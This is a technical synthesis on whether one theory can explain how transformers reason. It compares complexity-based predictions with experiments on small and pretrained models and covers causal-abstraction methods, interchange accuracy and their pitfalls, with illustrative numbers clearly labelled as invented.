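Altabaa and colleagues worked out what each theory predicts for 19 tasks, supplying new proofs where nobody had derived a prediction. All seven theories predict that looking for a single 1 is easy, and all that apply to reachability predict that it is hard, though some of those predictions depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory. The predictions differ on most of the other tasks. Star-free predicts that 8 of the 19 tasks are easy, while TC⁰ and MPC each predict that 17 are.

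The disagreement over induction is the most relevant to circuits. One version of the task requires a single lookup of the kind an induction head performs, and others chain two or three lookups. Even three lookups are easy according to every applicable theory except C-RASP, under which one is already hard because C-RASP cannot make a head's attention depend on a match between two tokens. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for a lookup task with m-bit keys, one ordinary attention head needs a width proportional to m, while a C-RASP program needs a size proportional to at least 2^m / m. With m = 20, that is roughly 20 against 50,000, ignoring constant factors.

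### Why none of the theories fits

They then tested the predictions in three ways. They trained a four-layer transformer on each task at input sizes from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples. They trained other small transformers on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. Finally, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models from several companies, with reasoning turned off, at sizes up to 128. A task counted as easy if accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, stayed above 90% at the largest sizes.

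This is how often each theory was right, out of the tasks to which it applies:

| Theory | Small transformers | Small transformers, longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
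| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

The last row is a baseline, calculated from the published grades, that calls every task hard. It does better on pretrained models than any of the theories, and it beats TC⁰ and MPC in every column. C-RASP has the best record of the six general theories, although it is the one that fails on induction. Much of its success comes from predicting difficulty in a set of mostly difficult tasks. The paper similarly reports that predictions of difficulty were much more accurate than predictions of ease.

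The individual failures are more useful than the totals. Small transformers learned majority and kept solving it at eight times the training length. This contradicts Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO, which all assume hard attention, where a head picks out a fixed number of positions and so can't average over the whole input. Small transformers also learned the single lookup, which contradicts C-RASP. Earlier work on induction heads made this result unsurprising, so evidence from circuits could have corrected the theory.

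TC⁰ and MPC allow both averaging and lookups, but they overestimate what transformers can learn. They predict that parity, binary addition and chains of lookups are easy, and the small transformers learned none of these beyond short inputs. MPC and BAPO limit how much information moves between positions but not the computation at each position, so they underestimate the difficulty of tasks in which that computation is the hard part.

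A framework can also predict a failure correctly but explain it wrongly. Under star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP, no transformer of the kind they describe can compute parity for inputs of every length. In the experiments, however, the networks couldn't even fit their training data. With eight-bit inputs and 65,536 training examples, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1%, although only 256 different inputs of that length exist. This looks like a failure of training, as Sensitivity suggests. The results were similar for edge existence, which asks whether a graph contains a given link. Small transformers failed when the only feedback was on the final answer, but the task became learnable with feedback on every edge.

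The theories also don't account for how a model represents word order. Altabaa and colleagues tested nine schemes for encoding position on longer inputs, and none worked for every task. Only one of the 27 combinations of scheme and model size solved the task of matching brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, and only in one of five runs. That single success is enough to count the task as "easy" in this test, while the main four-layer network failed it at sizes above 64.

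How hard a task is therefore depends partly on the network and its training budget. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), which linked transformers to MPC, trained a six-layer network on chains of lookups with unlimited data. On a chain of 16, its attention patterns closely resembled a theoretical solution called pointer doubling, which finds where one hop leads, then combines pairs of results to find where two, four, eight and sixteen hops lead. This takes only four doublings for 16 hops, whereas the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues needed a layer for every link it climbed. The paper calls its evidence for pointer doubling "not conclusive" because it rests on attention patterns. The result still seems at odds with the four-layer networks of Altabaa and colleagues, which learned two lookups only at the smallest size and never learned three. The training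 differed in several ways, and either result could be typical.

### Small and pretrained models succeed on different tasks

| Task | Small transformer trained on the task | Pretrained model, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? | Solved | Solved |
| Majority | Solved | Some success on short inputs |
| Item at a given position | Solved | Some success on short inputs |
| One lookup, as in an induction head | Solved | Failed |
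| Matching brackets, limited nesting | Solved | Failed |
| Does the graph contain this link? | Failed | Solved |
| Parity, binary addition, three lookups, reachability | Failed | Failed |

The row for one lookup is strange, because induction heads are among the best-documented parts of pretrained language models. Having the right heads evidently doesn't guarantee the right answer on long, artificial inputs. The theories describe only the architecture, but Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenization, training data, the training recipe and learning many tasks at once also affect what large models can do.

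The comparison is uneven, however, because each small network was given up to 65,536 examples of its task, while the pretrained models were given a description and three solved examples. It therefore mixes what a transformer can learn with what a pretrained model does when prompted with an unfamiliar task. Fine-tuning the pretrained models on the same examples would make the comparison fairer and might remove some of the differences.

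These theories arguably wouldn't unify the study of reasoning even if their predictions were perfect. Two tasks can both be easy and have unrelated mechanisms, and the theories don't distinguish the six-layer network's pointer doubling from the tree model's slower climb. They also cover only a single pass through the network, whereas a transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 (2025) solved most of the tasks at every size Altabaa and colleagues tried. The main exceptions were bracket matching (probably because of the answer format) and binary addition.

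## What a unified framework would have to show

Researchers have no agreed test for a unified account of how transformers reason. The requirements below are a synthesis drawn from the ways per-task studies and comparisons between tasks have gone wrong.

| A framework would have to | What has gone wrong without this |
|---|---|
| fix its operations before anyone looks at new tasks | "Suppression" fits heads that work in different ways |
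| predict the circuit and the errors on new task families | Researchers compared the name and colour tasks because their solutions already looked alike |
| pass specificity controls | In the Gemma 2 models, circuits for unrelated tasks shared most of their parts |
| name tasks it doesn't cover | A library of operations that can always grow is hard to refute |
| state which models it covers | Models of about the same size relied on different heads to identify an indirect object |

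To specify an operation, researchers have to state what it reads, what it does, what it passes on and where in the network it happens. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does part of this. It selects heads on strings of symbols and keeps the same heads for sentences, because choosing new heads for each task would show only that some heads matter for each task, which is nearly always true. However, it carries over only the choice of heads. The replacement activations for the sentences come from other sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heads' states transfer.

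A unified framework should make predictions for whole families of tasks set aside in advance. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has a private test set with names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. This catches methods that have memorised particular names, but it doesn't test whether they extend to new kinds of reasoning. The framework should also predict errors, because several procedures can give the same right answers, as with syllogisms. The digit circuits in the arithmetic study predicted failures on sums written in words, but that is only a different format of the same task.

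A specificity control would disable the proposed shared step and check that the model can still do tasks that don't use it. Some of these tasks should have the same answer format as tasks that do. The framework should also specify in advance which tasks don't use the step. For example, a framework built around looking up an intermediate item should probably exclude sums such as 42 + 20 − 15, most of which Llama-3-8B can do without passing a partial result from one position to another.

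*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a way to check which models a framework covers without first describing the procedure each one uses. The method makes variants of a model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. If two models use the same procedure, a model's internal states should be no more similar to its own variants' than to the other model's. The score is near 1 when similarity doesn't distinguish the models and near 0 when it always does.

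The first test of the method used networks that check whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10, with six handwritten procedures. Four procedures sorted the numbers and two counted them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. A framework tested only on Pythia might therefore fail to describe GPT-2 even on the field's standard task. But the method relies on a circuit to identify which components can safely be altered, so any mistakes in the circuit carry over into the score.

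### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

Several of these requirements depend on telling whether two internal states do the same job. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal description holds for a more complicated system, provides a way to do this. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory to compare a network with a proposed algorithm, treating each as a set of variables with rules for computing one variable from others. An alignment matches each variable in the algorithm to a group of the network's activations and ignores the remaining activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

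Their example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input, but replace the activations that supposedly represent whether the first pair matches with their values from a source input.

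| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle; triangle, square | matches | differs | false |
| Source: square, triangle; triangle, triangle | differs | matches | false |
| Base, with the first result taken from the source | differs | differs | true |

Both inputs have the answer "false", but the algorithm gives "true" after the swap. A network that also answers "true" can't just be copying the source's answer. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network answers as the algorithm says it should:

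interchange accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm agree / all swaps tested

If the base and source inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing, so the measure is ordinary accuracy. A score of 100% means the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, and a lower score means it is an approximate one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the shape algorithm, and it matched the algorithm on every possible swap, including all 531,441 combinations of a base input with two sources.

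*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented. A unified framework has to identify that location, because without it researchers can't test the same place on another task.

In trained networks, a variable is usually spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activations that puts the variable in a few dimensions. Researchers train the rotation so that swapping the values in those dimensions between inputs produces the answers the algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues found that this method located variables better than the others they tested, and that sparse features did no better than ordinary neurons.

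*Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao) shows how researchers can specify an algorithm before testing it. The paper trains a small transformer to add 1 to a binary number. Theory supplied a procedure that a two-layer transformer can carry out: flip each bit if every bit to its right is 1. The last bit always flips because it has no bits to its right. This turns 1011 into 1100.

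Lu and colleagues searched for each of the three steps in the trained network. Interchange accuracy was 0.98 for reading the bit, 0.96 for the check and 0.97 for the output, compared with 0.5 for chance. When they used a deliberately wrong specification, accuracy stayed at chance. It was also at chance early in training, then rose above 0.95 just as the network began to solve new problems.

This is strong evidence for the procedure on one task in one small network. Lu and colleagues also report consistent results for subtracting 1, where a borrow replaces the carry. Researchers could test whether the two tasks share a step by training one network on both and copying its internal state for a carry into a subtraction. If the step is shared, the copied state should flip the bit as a borrow does.

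### A cross-task test with invented numbers

Suppose a framework claims that syllogisms and two-hop recall share a step. In both, the model finds an intermediate item and writes it to a particular small subspace at the last word of the prompt, where later layers read it. Researchers choose the layer and subspace using syllogisms only and then leave them unchanged. They test the claim on this recall prompt:

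"The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is the"

The intermediate item is France and the answer is "euro". The state to insert comes from this syllogism:

"All members of the choir are residents of Japan. All residents of Japan are residents of Asia. Therefore, all members of the choir are residents of"

The syllogism's intermediate item is Japan and its answer is "Asia". If the framework is right, swapping the subspace should make the model answer "yen". This answer is useful evidence because neither prompt produces it alone. If the model says "Asia", the state probably carried the syllogism's answer instead of its intermediate item.

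The researchers also need three comparisons. A same-task swap takes Japan from another recall prompt, such as "The capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands is". An unrelated-task swap takes it from a prompt that lists countries to copy, including Japan. A random-site swap uses the syllogism again but moves a different subspace of the same size in the same layer.

**All numbers in this table are invented.** Each row represents 200 swaps across various countries and questions, using only prompts the model answers correctly without a swap.

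| Source of the inserted state | Subspace | Answers as the framework predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Another recall prompt | Proposed | 86% |
| Syllogism | Proposed | 64% |
| List-copying prompt that mentions the country | Proposed | 11% |
| Syllogism | Random | 3% |

The random site shows that the location matters, and the list-copying prompt shows that mentioning Japan isn't enough. The syllogism's state is less effective than one from the same task, which sets a realistic ceiling. Measured from the unrelated-task result, the transfer is

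(64 − 11) / (86 − 11) = 0.71

or about 71% of what a same-task swap achieves. With 200 swaps, the 64% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

If the list-copying prompt scored 60%, the subspace would probably hold any country the model had just read about, which would be evidence of a shared format but not of a shared step for finding the intermediate item. If the same-task swap scored only 15%, the subspace would not hold the intermediate item in recall, and that alone would count against the framework. If the syllogism's state did no better than the list-copying one, there would be no evidence that the tasks share the step.

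The test should also work in the other direction. Moving France from the recall prompt into the syllogism should produce "Europe" if the syllogism also includes the premise "All residents of France are residents of Europe." Success in only one direction would be ambiguous, as it was for circuits.

Some models may have no intermediate result that transfers between tasks. In the GPT-2 Medium circuit that Kim and colleagues found, for example, the intermediate result is a signal against the repeated term, so inserting it into a recall prompt should not produce "yen". A framework that covers GPT-2 Medium would have to predict this failure.

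### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

Interchange accuracy depends on the mapping between the network and the algorithm, and a sufficiently flexible mapping can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
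- In every layer, some internal state can produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be laid out in the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

This is roughly because the internal state uniquely determines the input. After a swap, a flexible mapping can therefore recover the inputs that the pieces came from, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and produce an internal state that makes the network output that answer. The mapping carries out the algorithm, and the network does little more than output the result.

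Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. They used Pythia models to test an algorithm for identifying indirect objects that first determines the order of the names. Only the 160- and 410-million-parameter models had learned the task, but a flexible mapping also matched the algorithm to the smaller models. Interchange accuracy was 100% even with randomly initialised models, which can't do the task at all. For the shape task, accuracy in a random network was over 80%.

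Training doesn't always find the mapping the theorem guarantees. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried an algorithm for the shape task that stores the first shape, accuracy stayed near 50% with every mapping they used. They suspect the most flexible mapping was still too limited, since the network does seem to represent that shape.

Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades earlier. An early account held that a physical system runs a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this account was too permissive. It also gives a small example of how a mapping can add a step.

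In this example, one system for the pairs task stores whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer directly from all four items. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but a mapping can define "the second pair matches" as "the first result agrees with the final answer", which is always correct. Under this mapping, the system is equivalent to the algorithm that checks both pairs and then compares them. Changing the first result in the new description also changes the stored answer, although the answer doesn't depend on that result in the original system.

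### Restricting the mapping

One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In Pythia-410M, a linear mapping matched the algorithm more closely as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start of training. This favours linear mappings, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't turn it into a formal argument. The linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Neural networks also seem to encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping could miss.

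Even a linear mapping can find a variable that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections leaves the model's behavior unchanged. A mapping can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

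In an example with invented numbers, the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The mapping treats the diagonal between the two as one variable. Swapping this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves the state by 2 along each direction. The verb direction goes from −1 to 1, so "is" becomes "are". The apparent effect of gender on the verb's number comes only from the intervention.

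Sutter, Yao and colleagues used linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations to find such features in pretrained models, on agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching the model under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for an algorithm to be a faithful account of it.

### Testing the mapping on something new

Held-out inputs make it harder for a mapping to succeed by memorising. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, interchange accuracy was low. The perfect scores on random networks are weaker evidence than they seem, because those tests used new sentences with names the mapping had seen in training.

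As controls, researchers can fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network, and they can try to fit a deliberately wrong algorithm, as Lu and colleagues did. If either attempt succeeds, a high score for the proposed algorithm is weak evidence. Neither control fully rules out parasite features, since a trained model may contain suitable directions that an untrained one lacks.

A cross-task test is stricter because researchers fit the mapping on one task family and then freeze it. A lookup table for syllogisms would have no entry for the Eiffel Tower. A parasite feature that pushed the model towards "Asia" would also fail, because the correct answer to the recall prompt is "yen". Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly hold that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings to allow.

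However, researchers still have to decide how flexible the mapping may be before they freeze it. If it is too rigid, they may miss a step that two tasks share, and if it is too flexible, they may fit quirks of the first task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They note that researchers had a similar argument about probes and never settled it. Proposed solutions included limiting a probe's ability to memorise, reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, and measuring description length.

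### The economy test

Description length also helps decide whether a unified framework is worth having. The economy test, which is part of this synthesis too, compares one shared account plus the additions each task needs with a set of separate accounts. The shared version should be shorter in total and predict the model's behaviour equally well:

shared + addition₁ + … + additionₙ < separate₁ + … + separateₙ

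Suppose researchers have separate accounts of four task families, each 12 statements long, for a total of 48. The shared account is 10 statements long. These numbers are invented:

| Addition per family | Shared account plus additions | Separate accounts | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 statements | 10 + 4 × 5 = 30 | 48 | Shared |
| 11 statements | 10 + 4 × 11 = 54 | 48 | Separate |

To break even, the shared account has to save an average of 2.5 statements per family. With only two families, it would have to save 5 per family. It is therefore hard to show that a general framework is useful by comparing two tasks, even if they share a step.

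The length of a unified account has to include its mapping. A mapping that computes every answer itself would then be long, because its description would contain the algorithm and the lookup table. A vocabulary that hides differences between tasks would also add length. If "suppression" means different things in two tasks, the account has to include both definitions. Researchers also need to agree on the language before they measure length, because otherwise anyone can shorten an account by inventing a word for a whole procedure.

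Two accounts predict equally well if they are equally accurate about the model's outputs on the same held-out prompts, including those the model gets wrong. A short account that misses many of the model's errors shouldn't rank above a longer one that explains them. One way to combine length and accuracy is to add to each account a list of corrections to its wrong predictions and count that list as part of its length.

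Sun and Toneva propose a related measure of how abstract an interpretation is, interpretive compression. They also cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that several algorithms can fit the same circuit and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. Economy can help choose between algorithms that fit equally well, but it doesn't show which one the model runs. Nothing obvious in training prevents duplicate mechanisms, and a model that uses four procedures where one would do needs a longer description. An accurate account of such a model would do poorly on economy, which would be informative about the model.

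### When separate accounts are better

If the task-specific additions to a unified framework are nearly as long as the separate accounts, researchers should keep the separate ones. They are easier to check, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. A shared account that is slightly wrong about every task may also be less useful for fixing a particular failure, such as a model repeating a wrong answer from earlier in the prompt.

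A unified framework might be useful for syllogisms and two-hop recall but not for arithmetic, where the model may rely on many small rules. A shared account of the first two and a separate account of arithmetic could then be shorter than one account of all three or three separate accounts. To test this, researchers need good per-task studies that report the model's errors. Otherwise, a shared account might look better only because the separate accounts were poor.
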